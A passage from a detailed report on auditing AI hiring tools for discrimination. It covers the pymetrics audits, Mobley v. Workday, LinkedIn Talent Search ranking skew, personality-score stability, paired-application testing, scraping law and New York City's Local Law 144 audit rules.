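| Termination | Either side, for any reason, with 30 days' notice | Only for a breach, or once the current round is published |
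| Deletion | Everything within 24 hours of the end | Individual records deleted, but counts by job, month and group kept |
| Remedies | Company may start before publication | The same, if it records the date of each fix and keeps the old scores |

A vendor that doesn't have to share anything may well refuse the stricter rule on termination. The auditor should at least ask to keep the counts, since they contain no individual records and preserve most of the information needed for a later round.

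### The 2020 audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics let researchers from Northeastern University examine its model-building process in the summer of 2020, under a contract signed that March. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "cooperative audit" for this arrangement.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, in full, before the researchers delivered their findings. The researchers had considered working for free, but worried that this would exploit the graduate students involved and exclude future auditors who had no other funding. They published the contract and the budget online. They kept their tests secret from pymetrics, asked its staff only general questions, and had the final say over what they wrote. If they found a problem, they had to give the company 30 days to fix it before making it public.

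These safeguards made it hard for pymetrics to influence the findings, but the company had already helped set the audit's scope. The two sides agreed that the auditors wouldn't challenge the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness or examine intersectional groups such as Black women. The audit also excluded the company's yearly checks on models already in use and the question of whether its games predict job performance. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, although Wilson and colleagues state that the company did not alter the methods or results. The public version of the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits the section on model training because pymetrics asked the researchers to redact it.

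The auditors worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided. It held eight of the documents in which the company's data scientists build models: a blank template, six from recent client projects, and one complete project with its data. The company says it tests every model before release on past players who have stated their sex and race, typically more than 10,000 people with equal numbers from each group. A model can go live only if the lowest group pass rate is at least 80% of the highest, both when the top half of players pass and when only the top 30% do.

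The auditors confirmed that the code did this. They then played the part of a dishonest client and supplied manipulated training data to try to get a biased model released. They failed because every path through the code led to the fairness test. They also found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent that, which the auditors considered reasonable.

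Wilson and colleagues also looked at how pymetrics filled in missing game results. Some groups had more missing results than others, but filling them in other ways changed the impact ratios little. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

### Why did two studies of pymetrics disagree?

The 2026 study measured applicants' outcomes and found adverse impact against Black applicants at about a tenth of the positions tested. This doesn't contradict the first study, which checked whether pymetrics tested its models as promised.

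A model can meet a fairness standard on the test set but not on the people who apply for a particular job. Suppose it passes 60% of players who take risks in the games and 30% of cautious players. In the test set, 60% of the men and 45% of the women take risks, so the model passes 48% of the men and 43.5% of the women, and the impact ratio is 0.91. At one employer, 80% of the male applicants and 30% of the female applicants take risks. The model then passes 54% of the men and 39% of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.72.

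Pymetrics told the auditors that it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The 2020 audit didn't cover these retests, which were the part of the process most likely to reveal the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found. The 2026 study doesn't show whether the retests took place. It pooled four years of results, so a position could show adverse impact even if pymetrics had replaced the model for that position partway through.

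The test set may also have been less representative than the auditors believed. Pymetrics told them that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, yet only about 40% of applicants in the 2026 data had stated their race. The difference could be due to employers that didn't allow the survey. Either way, the test set was limited to people who had answered.

The 2020 auditors had code but few real outcomes, while Bommasani and colleagues had outcomes but couldn't see how pymetrics had built the models. An auditor with both code and outcomes could rerun the original fairness tests for the positions with the worst ratios and find out whether the models had failed before release or only with real applicants.

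### What could Barcelona's agency not see?

A deployer can give an auditor access without asking the vendor, but only to what the deployer itself can see. Barcelona Activa cooperated fully with Galdón-Clavell but couldn't tell her how the TalentClue platform matched and ranked candidates, or how much weight the platform gave each piece of information. The agency also had no access to any fairness tests the vendor might have run.

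The lack of a record of excluded candidates probably weakened the audit most. Suppose 100 men and 100 women in the database are suitable for a job. The platform returns 60 of the men and 40 of the women, and the analyst shortlists a fifth of each group, 12 men and 8 women. The agency sees only the candidates the platform returned, so it calculates an impact ratio of 1.00, although the ratio is 0.67 when measured against all the suitable candidates.

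The agency could have closed part of the gap itself by recording its analysts' search terms and filters. An auditor could then have repeated old searches and checked who was missing from the results.

Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies demand documentation, evaluation results and operational data before they buy a system. An agency has far more leverage before it signs a contract than afterwards. For a recurring audit, the contract should also require the vendor to log the candidates it excludes and announce each change to the ranking. A small employer is unlikely to get these terms alone, but a group of public agencies buying together might.

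The EU's AI Act will help only partly. Article 72 requires vendors of high-risk systems to monitor how they perform after sale, but Galdón-Clavell points out that deployers hold much of the necessary data. A vendor can ask its clients for this data. According to Wilson and colleagues, Pymetrics did so to study how its clients' hires performed.

### Are companies' reasons for refusing any good?

The most familiar reason for refusing auditors access is trade secrecy, and some laws recognise it. California's privacy law, for example, doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is arguably the most valuable secret an auditor might ask for. But Bommasani and colleagues didn't need it to measure adverse impact, and the Northeastern team read source code without taking it off pymetrics' virtual computer. Trade secrecy justifies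 controls on how auditors see code, but it's a poor reason to withhold records of which applicants passed.

Vendors also owe confidentiality to their clients. For the 2020 audit, pymetrics removed the clients' names. Hiding clients' identities is harder with applicant records, because a job title, a city and a date may be enough to identify an employer. If a vendor's contracts say the records belong to its clients, it may not have the right to share them. The vendor can add permission for audits to its standard contract for future clients, but older contracts may still prevent it from sharing existing clients' records.

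From the company's point of view, liability is a much better reason to refuse. An audit puts a disparity in writing, where applicants' lawyers may find it. Legal risk also affects what cooperative auditors can examine. Wilson and colleagues explain that pymetrics could have created grounds for a legal dispute if it had chosen less accurate models to improve fairness for combinations of race and gender that regulators did not recognise, such as Black women.

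Refusing an audit may be the safer choice for a company, even though it is worse for applicants, because few applicants can sue over a disparity that nobody has measured. An employer can still be liable for adverse impact it didn't know about, which is the usual argument for finding and fixing it. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own study will discourage vendors from sharing data.

If so, the vendors that agree are probably those that expect to pass, and published cooperative audits will make the industry look better than it is. Pymetrics had made fairness a selling point but still had disparities at dozens of positions.

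### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can give outsiders access to a system that its vendor would never open voluntarily. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplied recruitment software to many of the employers that had rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. American plaintiffs can demand relevant evidence from the other side before trial, a process called discovery, but discovery in this case has produced much less than an auditor would need.

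On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge rejected two of the plaintiffs' main requests, for the data from Workday's own bias tests and for the applicant data of Workday's customers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the judge held the test data to be protected by attorney-client privilege, because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. As for the applicant data, the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that a party has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and under Workday's standard contract, customers own their data. The plaintiffs did obtain some other material.

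If other courts follow this ruling, a vendor could test its software every month under its lawyers' direction and never have to show anyone the results. It would have to be careful about advertising the results, because a company that discloses privileged material can lose the protection. The ruling on customer data makes the split between vendors and deployers worse. Plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers, but only one by one, and the employers may know very little about the model.

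In June, the district judge in the Workday case let claims under California law proceed because the company has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that she also allowed new allegations of disability discrimination by proxy that month but struck out a new theory about race.

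The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which the court provisionally allowed to proceed as a group claim in May 2025. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed classes and break up the group bringing the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

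Evidence is lacking partly because the plaintiffs could get only limited data. Their expert didn't analyse age because the discovery data don't include it. Workday also points out that people who applied to the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features report the same outcomes as people who applied to nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because the statements come from people who joined the lawsuit after being rejected or hearing nothing, so they would look alike even if the features had greatly reduced older applicants' chances.

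An auditor could use the 112 employers for a much better test, comparing older and younger applicants' selection rates before and after each employer switched a feature on, with employers that never did as a control group. She would need applicants' ages, the outcomes of their applications and the date of each switch.

### A legal right of access

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider making vendors open their data to researchers. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern "systemic risks", which include threats to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

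If the regulator approves, the platform has to supply the data. The platform can object that access would expose trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The platform therefore can't end the project because it dislikes a draft. The Act also requires a yearly independent audit of each such platform's compliance, and Cen and Alur note that the same auditor can't do it for more than ten years in a row.

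The Digital Services Act's rules on data access cover very little of the hiring industry. LinkedIn is on the EU's list of very large platforms, so researchers could plausibly request data on who sees its job advertisements. Its paid search tool for recruiters is a less certain case, because the Act concerns services that spread users' content to the public. Pymetrics and Workday sell software to employers, and the access rules don't cover that business. Jobindex runs a public job portal, but it is probably too small for the list, since Denmark has only about 6 million people. The AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk but gives researchers no similar right of access.

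A law for hiring vendors would need a different threshold, such as the number of applicants they screen each year. Pymetrics screened about 3.4 million people worldwide in four years, which is a large number of job seekers even though it would be a tiny user base for a social network. The law should also specify records of outcomes for each position, with lasting applicant IDs and yearly updates. A right to query the model would also help auditors of software that reads CVs, since they can write test CVs themselves. It would be less useful for pymetrics, where the input is a record of how real people played the games.

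In Europe, a law giving researchers a right of access to vendors' data would also have to deal with the AI Act, which bars companies that rely on its permission to process ethnicity data from passing those data to other parties. The right would cover only data that exist, so a vendor that wanted to avoid scrutiny could stop asking applicants about race. Legislators could prevent this by requiring vendors to offer applicants a voluntary demographic survey and report how many people answered it.

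## What can outsiders measure without the company's help?

Auditors with no contract and no legal right of access can still use a hiring system as a customer or applicant would. They can pay for a recruiter's account and search for candidates, or upload CVs and record the scores. This shows them what the software returns, but not what employers do with it.

Behzad and colleagues took the first approach with LinkedIn Talent Search, the tool recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. LinkedIn had already published fairness figures for the same tool, so the outsiders could check their results against those figures.

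### How LinkedIn measured and re-ranked its own lists

When a recruiter enters a search, LinkedIn finds the members who match it, and a model scores them on how well they fit and how likely they are to reply. LinkedIn's engineers Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a further step, which reorders the list so that women's share of the top results stays close to their share of all matching members. They measure the remaining gap with skew at rank k:

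$$\text{skew at } k = \ln\left(\frac{\text{group's share of the top } k}{\text{group's share of all matching candidates}}\right)$$

Suppose women make up 40% of the matching candidates but only 7 of the first 25, or 28%. Their skew at rank 25 is ln(0.28/0.40), or −0.36. Men hold 72% of the places against 60% of the pool, so their skew is +0.18. The worst-group skew is the lower of the two, −0.36. Raising e to that power gives 0.70, so women had 70% of the places they would have had in a proportional ranking.

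The re-ranking method fills the list one place at a time. If a group makes up a share p of the pool, the first k places should include at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining member gets the next place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum. Suppose again that 40% of the pool are women, and that the model scores every man above every woman. The list then repeats the pattern man, man, woman, man, woman, so the first 25 places include exactly 10 women. The method always meets its minimums with up to three groups but can fail with four or more, so it is less suited to combinations of sex and race.

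LinkedIn tested re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the reordered lists.

| | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimums | 33% | 95% |
| Average worst-group skew at rank 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then introduced re-ranking for all recruiters.

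Because LinkedIn assigned recruiters at random, this is strong evidence that re-ranking balanced the lists. However, like Barcelona's records, skew does not account for suitable people whom the search left out.

LinkedIn's published figures may use base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones. In a worked example, Geyik and colleagues give the natural logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value (the natural one is −0.69). If the results are also in base 10, the figure of −0.259 before re-ranking would mean 55% of the proportional share instead of 77%. The re-ranked figure is close to parity in either base.

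### What the outside audit found

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Behzad and colleagues ran 78 searches from New York State and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. Forty of the searches used plain job titles, such as "civil engineer" or "paralegal", and for these the researchers recorded the first 200 people in the New York City area. A language model drafted the other 38 from real job advertisements, and the researchers narrowed each one until they could collect all the results. They repeated many searches on five consecutive days and inferred gender mainly from first names.

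The first two columns of figures in the table come from the audit. The last is a calculation of what a random shuffle would produce if women made up 40% of a very long list.

| Rank | Average worst-group skew | Share of proportional places | Worst-group skew from a random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | 70% | −0.19 |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% | −0.13 |
| 75 | −0.247 | 78% | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% | −0.09 |

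All four audit figures are significantly worse than LinkedIn's −0.011. But worst-group skew can never be above zero, because when one group is overrepresented, another is underrepresented. Chance alone therefore lowers the average, and a random shuffle would also have failed this comparison. The test shows that the lists were less balanced than LinkedIn's re-ranking should make them, but not which sex was worse off.

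In the top 25 results for the detailed searches, skew averaged −0.144 for women and +0.040 for men. For the job-title searches, the averages were −0.253 and +0.012. When Behzad and colleagues shuffled the candidates at random, they got −0.105 for women and −0.064 for men. In the detailed searches, women therefore did only a little worse than chance, while men did clearly better. These figures suggest that men had a real but moderate advantage on the first page of 25 results.

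The direction also varied by occupation. Women were scarce near the top for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, while men were scarce there for human resources managers and interior designers.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some form of re-ranking, because the gaps get smaller further down the lists. This is weak evidence, because in any list, however biased, a group's share of the top k must approach its share of the whole list as k approaches the end. Six of the eight lists that the researchers chose for their complete data had fewer than 200 people, and one had only 111, so its top 100 was nearly everyone.

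The audit also looked at race but found no consistent pattern. Its race labels came from names alone and agreed with the researchers' own judgments only 72% of the time, even with just two categories, white and other. LinkedIn's race estimates also use addresses, which the auditors didn't have.

### Why might the two sets of figures differ?

LinkedIn calculated women's share from everyone who matched a search, but the auditors could not see some of those people. Suppose the top 25 has 10 women and 15 men, in proportion to the pool, but three of the women's profiles are hidden from the auditor. She sees 7 women among 22 people, or 32%. If women still make up 40% of the visible pool, she calculates a skew of −0.23 even though the full list is proportional. Hidden profiles can't fully explain the scarcity of women at the top, because women were also often scarce there in 12 searches where less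 than 1% of profiles were hidden.

Errors in inferred gender probably explain even less. If the auditor's labels disagreed with LinkedIn's for a random 5% of people, a perfectly re-ranked list with 40% women would appear to have a worst-group skew of roughly −0.07 at rank 25 and −0.04 at rank 100.

Rounding matters most near the top of the ranking. If women make up 35% of the pool, their exact share of the first 25 places is 8.75. The re-ranking method may stop at 8, which gives a skew of −0.09. At rank 100, rounding down could produce a skew of −0.213 only for a group that made up about 5% of the pool or less. Behzad and colleagues also subtracted the smallest skew possible at each rank, and the pattern stayed the same.

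The auditors also entered fixed searches, while LinkedIn's averages came from searches by real recruiters, who refine them as they go.

That leaves the possibility that LinkedIn has changed the system since 2019. The audit's figure at rank 100 is much closer to LinkedIn's result without re-ranking (−0.259) than with it (−0.011), assuming that both used natural logarithms. This would be expected if LinkedIn had weakened or removed re-ranking, but an outsider can't confirm that it did. The auditors also never saw the notice that LinkedIn says it shows recruiters when a group is under-represented in their results.

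LinkedIn could settle much of this by publishing current figures for the same 78 searches. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company said it would explore audits by vetted outside experts.

### Who drops out of the top results?

A recruiter who repeats a search later in the week may not see the same people. Behzad and colleagues measured this with churn, the share of a group's members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day:

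$$\text{churn} = \frac{\text{group members in the top } k \text{ on the first day but not on the later day}}{\text{group members in the top } k \text{ on the first day}}$$

If 10 women and 15 men are in the top 25 on Monday, and 4 of those women and 5 of those men are gone on Tuesday, churn is 40% for women and 33% for men.

| Searches and cut-off | One day later: women | One day later: men | Four days later: women | Four days later: men |
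|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles, top 25 | 39% | 34% | 81% | 73% |
| Detailed searches, top 25 | 45% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Job titles, top 50 | 25% | 21% | 55% | 47% |
| Detailed searches, top 50 | 26% | 26% | 39% | 41% |

In a statistical model that combined the searches, women's churn was 7.1 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 3.7 points higher in the top 50. Both differences were significant, but there was no significant difference at ranks 75 or 100. The article's main text gives a difference of about 7 points for both the top 25 and the top 50, which overstates the top-50 difference. The averages in the table suggest that the top-50 difference comes from the job-title searches alone.

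Women's higher churn may partly result from their lower positions. Someone at rank 24 leaves the top 25 by slipping two places, while someone at rank 3 has to slip 23. Behzad and colleagues checked whether churn depended on the size of each group, but not on starting rank. A later audit could compare women and men who start at the same rank. Even then, an outsider can't tell whether a person disappeared because an employer hired them, they edited their profile, or the software reordered the list.

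Five days are too few to show a trend, but more than a third of the people on the first page were gone a day later, so a single day's list can mislead. An auditor who returns every year should repeat each search on several days and average the results, or she may mistake ordinary turnover for a change in the system.

### What can an outsider see with a cheap account?

LinkedIn sells its full recruiting product only to established companies, for many thousands of dollars per recruiter each year. Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month after a free trial.

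| Limit of the account | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| Full profiles only within three steps of the account holder (contacts of contacts of contacts) | By the researchers' rough estimate, about 4.5 million people within reach |
| 2,000 candidates a day | At the auditors' pace of eight job titles a day, 25 days to run 40 titles five times each |
| First 1,000 results of any search | Complete lists only for narrow searches |
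| No sign of who is looking for work, and no record of hires | No selection rates and no explanation for people who disappear |

Among the first 200 results, LinkedIn hid no profiles of software developers, but it hid 93 of retail salespeople and 125 of carpenters. The audit is therefore most informative about occupations close to the account holder's own network, and provides little information about many manual and service jobs.

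The profiles an auditor can see depend on the account's contacts, which also complicates repeat audits. If the account holder gains contacts during the year, she can see more people, and the measured skew may change even if the ranking doesn't. An auditor using someone else's account would see a different pool. It seems best to reserve one account for the audit, add no contacts to it, and publish the number of hidden profiles in each round. Searching on the same days from a second account with a different network would show how much the results depend on the account used.

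Behzad and colleagues also wanted to run experiments with invented profiles, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them. They ask LinkedIn to let auditors create test profiles that real recruiters can't see, and to provide search access that doesn't depend on a personal account. Both changes would make a yearly audit much easier to repeat.

### Scoring the same people months apart

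An auditor can also test whether a system scores the same person consistently. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality traits from a CV or social media profile. Employers could use the scores to rank applicants.

Ninety-four graduate students at New York University took part, and nearly all supplied CVs and LinkedIn addresses. The researchers spent about $3,000 on subscriptions and collected scores between November 2020 and September 2021. They then calculated how similarly two sets of scores ranked the students, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Each range in the table covers all the traits the program scored.

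| Comparison | Humantic AI | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| Same CV, 31 days apart | 0.96 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same CV in two file formats | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| CV and LinkedIn profile | 0.09 to 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.22 to 0.77 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

Rhea and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.90, a standard from psychological testing for decisions about individuals. The lowest correlation over time was 0.22, for Humantic AI's "dominance" score. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation that low means two randomly chosen people would swap places about 42% of the time, compared with 50% if their order were random.

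The students may have edited their LinkedIn profiles in the meantime, so the last row doesn't show that the software changed. The first row is a cleaner test because the CVs were identical, and both programs were stable in that test.

When outsiders rescore stored files, earlier tests can affect later ones. If a CV contained both an email address and a link to a LinkedIn profile, Humantic AI connected the two and used the connection in later scores. The researchers could change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a linked CV containing words such as "sneaky" and "adversarial". They had to remove names, email addresses and links from the CVs to keep their tests separate.

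These results are more than five years old, and both products may have changed. The study didn't measure discrimination in hiring, and most of its racial groups were too small to compare. But an impact ratio could easily miss the kind of problem the study found, because a program whose scores depend on the file format may still pass every group at the same rate.

### What do paired applications add?

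An auditor can send an employer pairs of invented applications that are equally strong and differ only in a signal such as the name. This rules out differences in experience, which may explain gaps in real applicants' results. The auditor randomizes which version goes first and records which applications get replies. If nothing else relevant differs, a consistent gap in reply rates shows that the signal affected the decision.

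Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs, each with one white-sounding and one Black-sounding name. Employers reply to both applicants in 100 pairs, only to the white-named one in 60, only to the Black-named one in 35, and to neither in 805. The reply rates are 16.0% and 13.5%. Only the 95 pairs with different outcomes contain evidence of unequal treatment, so the test, called McNemar's test, compares 60 with 35:

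$$z = \frac{60-35}{\sqrt{60+35}} \approx 2.6$$

This is significant at the 5% level. The ordinary test for two separate groups would give a z of only about 1.6, because it doesn't account for the matching.

Repeating the experiment shows whether the gap has changed, but this takes far more applications than finding the original gap, because both rounds contain chance variation. If the gap in this example disappeared, a second round of 1,000 pairs would show a statistically significant change less than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 2,400 pairs in each round.

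Audits are easier to repeat when software makes the decision, because the auditor can test each new version with the same CVs, as long as the software keeps no record of earlier submissions. Human recruiters may recognise a CV they have seen before, so an auditor who tests them needs new CVs of the same quality in every round.

Writing test CVs by hand is expensive. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models instead in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They first generate a CV without personal characteristics, then separately add a single signal, such as age or disability, without changing the qualifications. They include both candidates who fit the job and candidates who don't, so the test can also detect when a signal unfairly promotes someone.

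The researchers tried this method with 100 invented candidates, five vacancies and nine signals. For every signal, changes in scores and in who stayed near the top were within their tolerances, but two other ranking measures gave borderline results. One of those results was for the neutral CVs, which had no added signal, so a borderline result isn't necessarily evidence of bias. The ranking program was a stand-in for commercial software, so the trial didn't measure how any deployed product treats people.

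Yashwant and colleagues warn that a language model may favour text written by a model of the same family. They recommend using different families to write and to score the CVs. An auditor who repeats the test should also reuse the original CVs, because a newer language model would write different ones and make the rounds harder to compare.

Paired applications can't replace records of real applicants because they measure the effect of a signal only on CVs the auditor chose. If all of those CVs are excellent, they may all pass even though the system discriminates among borderline candidates. Paired applications also don't work on a platform that verifies identities.

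### Is scraping legal, and what if the company blocks the auditor?

Sites such as LinkedIn forbid automated data collection (scraping) and false identities in their terms of service. Researchers in the United States long feared that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, went to court over their plan to test hiring websites with fictitious accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy against prosecuting people merely for breaking terms of service, and gave fictional accounts on hiring sites as an example.

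A company can still sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn brought such a claim against hiQ Labs, a business that scraped members' public profiles. In April 2022, a federal appeals court held that scraping public pages probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But in November, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. An academic auditor who sells nothing would be a less attractive target, and LinkedIn might struggle to prove a financial loss, but defending even a weak claim could cost more than the audit.

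The ruling on public pages gives little protection to audits that collect data from behind a paid login, as Behzad and colleagues did. Continuing after the company objects is riskier still. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court found a company liable under the Act for continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. An auditor who loses her account should therefore get legal advice before opening another.

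In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data on very large platforms, but data in a paid search tool for recruiters probably don't count as public.

For a recurring audit, losing access may be a more immediate danger than a lawsuit. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers' browsers. A company can also notice an audit without blocking it. Humantic AI realised within a week that Rhea and colleagues were auditing it and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined because they wanted to stay independent, but they couldn't rule out that the company had changed its software in response.

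The risk of being blocked accumulates over repeated rounds. If there is a 20% chance of a block in each of five yearly rounds, the chance of completing all five is about one in three. The company can also learn what to look for from the first published round, especially if the auditor releases her code and search terms, as Behzad and colleagues did. She can reduce the risk by collecting several rounds before publishing any, although this leaves applicants exposed to a known problem for longer. She should also make each round complete enough to stand alone, because if the company blocks her after a critical first report, she can't run a second round to check whether it fixed the problem.

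## What have New York City's compulsory annual audits shown?

Since July 2023, New York City has required many employers to publish the results of annual audits of their hiring systems. This can give outsiders figures that are otherwise hard to get. Some published audits show large racial disparities, but few employers have posted one. Missing data and the pooling of data across employers also make it hard to tell how a particular employer's applicants fare.

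### Which tools does the law cover?

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in its 2023 rules. The law now covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's rating equal weight therefore appears to be exempt. Gerchick and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

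The law protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees being considered for promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need no audit for software that searches a CV database or invites people to apply. Jobindex's recommendations and LinkedIn Talent Search would mostly fall outside the law even if a New York employer used them. For the law to apply, the job must also be linked to an office in the city, unless an employment agency based there uses the tool.

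### How does the yearly procedure work?

An employer may not use a covered tool if more than a year has passed since the tool's last audit.

1. The employer or the vendor hires an auditor. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.
2. The auditor obtains records of how the tool has treated applicants or, in some cases, test data.
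3. If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it only scores them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Either way, the auditor compares the sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two.
4. The employer posts a summary on the employment section of its website or links to one. It must include the audit's date, the source of the data, the figures for each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer started using the tool. The summary must stay up for six months after the tool's last use.
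5. The employer notifies applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no action after a bad result. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men score above the median but only 3 of 12 Asian women do, for an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish this result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

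The city's other example contains an arithmetic error. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 pass. The table that splits them by sex lists only 395, of whom 172 pass. The 13 missing applicants can't account for the 32 missing passes. The Hispanic impact ratio is 0.97 in the first table but would be 0.84 with the second table's figures. BABL AI's 2023 summary for pymetrics also had tables that did not add up.

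An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so using one every day for a year could cost up to $546,500. Failing to notify an applicant is a further violation. The employer is responsible for these violations even if the vendor arranged the audit.

### Whose data can the auditor use?

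The rules allow different data depending on how long the employer has used the tool.

| Employer's situation | Its own records alone | Records pooled from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | None exist | Yes | Yes |
| Has used it, but has too few records | No | Yes, if it adds its own | Yes |
| Has enough records | Yes | Yes, if it adds its own | No |

Data count as enough if they allow a "statistically significant" audit, but the Department has not defined that term and leaves the decision to the auditor. It also sets no standard for test data. Auditors can't infer applicants' race or sex to fill in missing data, which rules out methods such as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

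An employer that relies on pooled data must contribute its own records, but there is no minimum share, and the other employers may have hired for quite different jobs. Suppose an employer passes 40% of 500 men and 20% of 500 women, an impact ratio of 0.50. If it adds these records to a pool of 50,000 men and 50,000 women, both with a 40% pass rate, the pooled ratio is 0.995. The employer can post that figure on its website, and a job seeker would have no way of knowing that women there passed at half the rate of men.

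### What is wrong with the median?

Employers rarely interview exactly the top half of their applicants, so Gerchick and colleagues call the median cut-off unrealistic and recommend measuring disparities at every possible cut-off. The table uses two invented tools, each scoring 500 men and 500 women, to show how the median cut-off can overstate or understate disparities.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
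|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A: above the median (published) | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Tool A: top tenth (interviewed) | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |
| Tool B: above the median (published) | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Tool B: all but the bottom tenth (interviewed) | 450 (90%) | 450 (90%) | 1.00 |

The employer with tool A would publish a perfect result while interviewing women at less than half the rate of men. The employer with tool B interviews men and women at the same rate but would publish a result that looks like severe adverse impact.

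The measure also fails when many applicants get the same score. If a tool rates people from one to five stars and gives 60% of them five, the median is five and nobody scores above it. Every group's rate is then zero, so the auditor can't calculate a ratio.

The median is still better than the measure in the Department's first draft, which compared average scores. If two groups average 20 and 30 points, the ratio is 0.67. Adding 100 points to everyone's score raises the ratio to 0.92 but does not change anyone's rank or the share of each group scoring above the median.

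### How many employers have posted an audit?

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports an early check of compliance in which student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Some employers posted these documents where job seekers would struggle to find them.

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have decided that their tool did not meet the definition. An outsider can't tell these employers apart from those that ignored the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The definition also gives an employer with a poor result a reason to rely on the tool slightly less and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than a random sample would be.

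Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, counting each set of results for a particular tool and position as one audit. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a published audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, but this figure includes software that the law doesn't cover.

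### How many audits "passed"?

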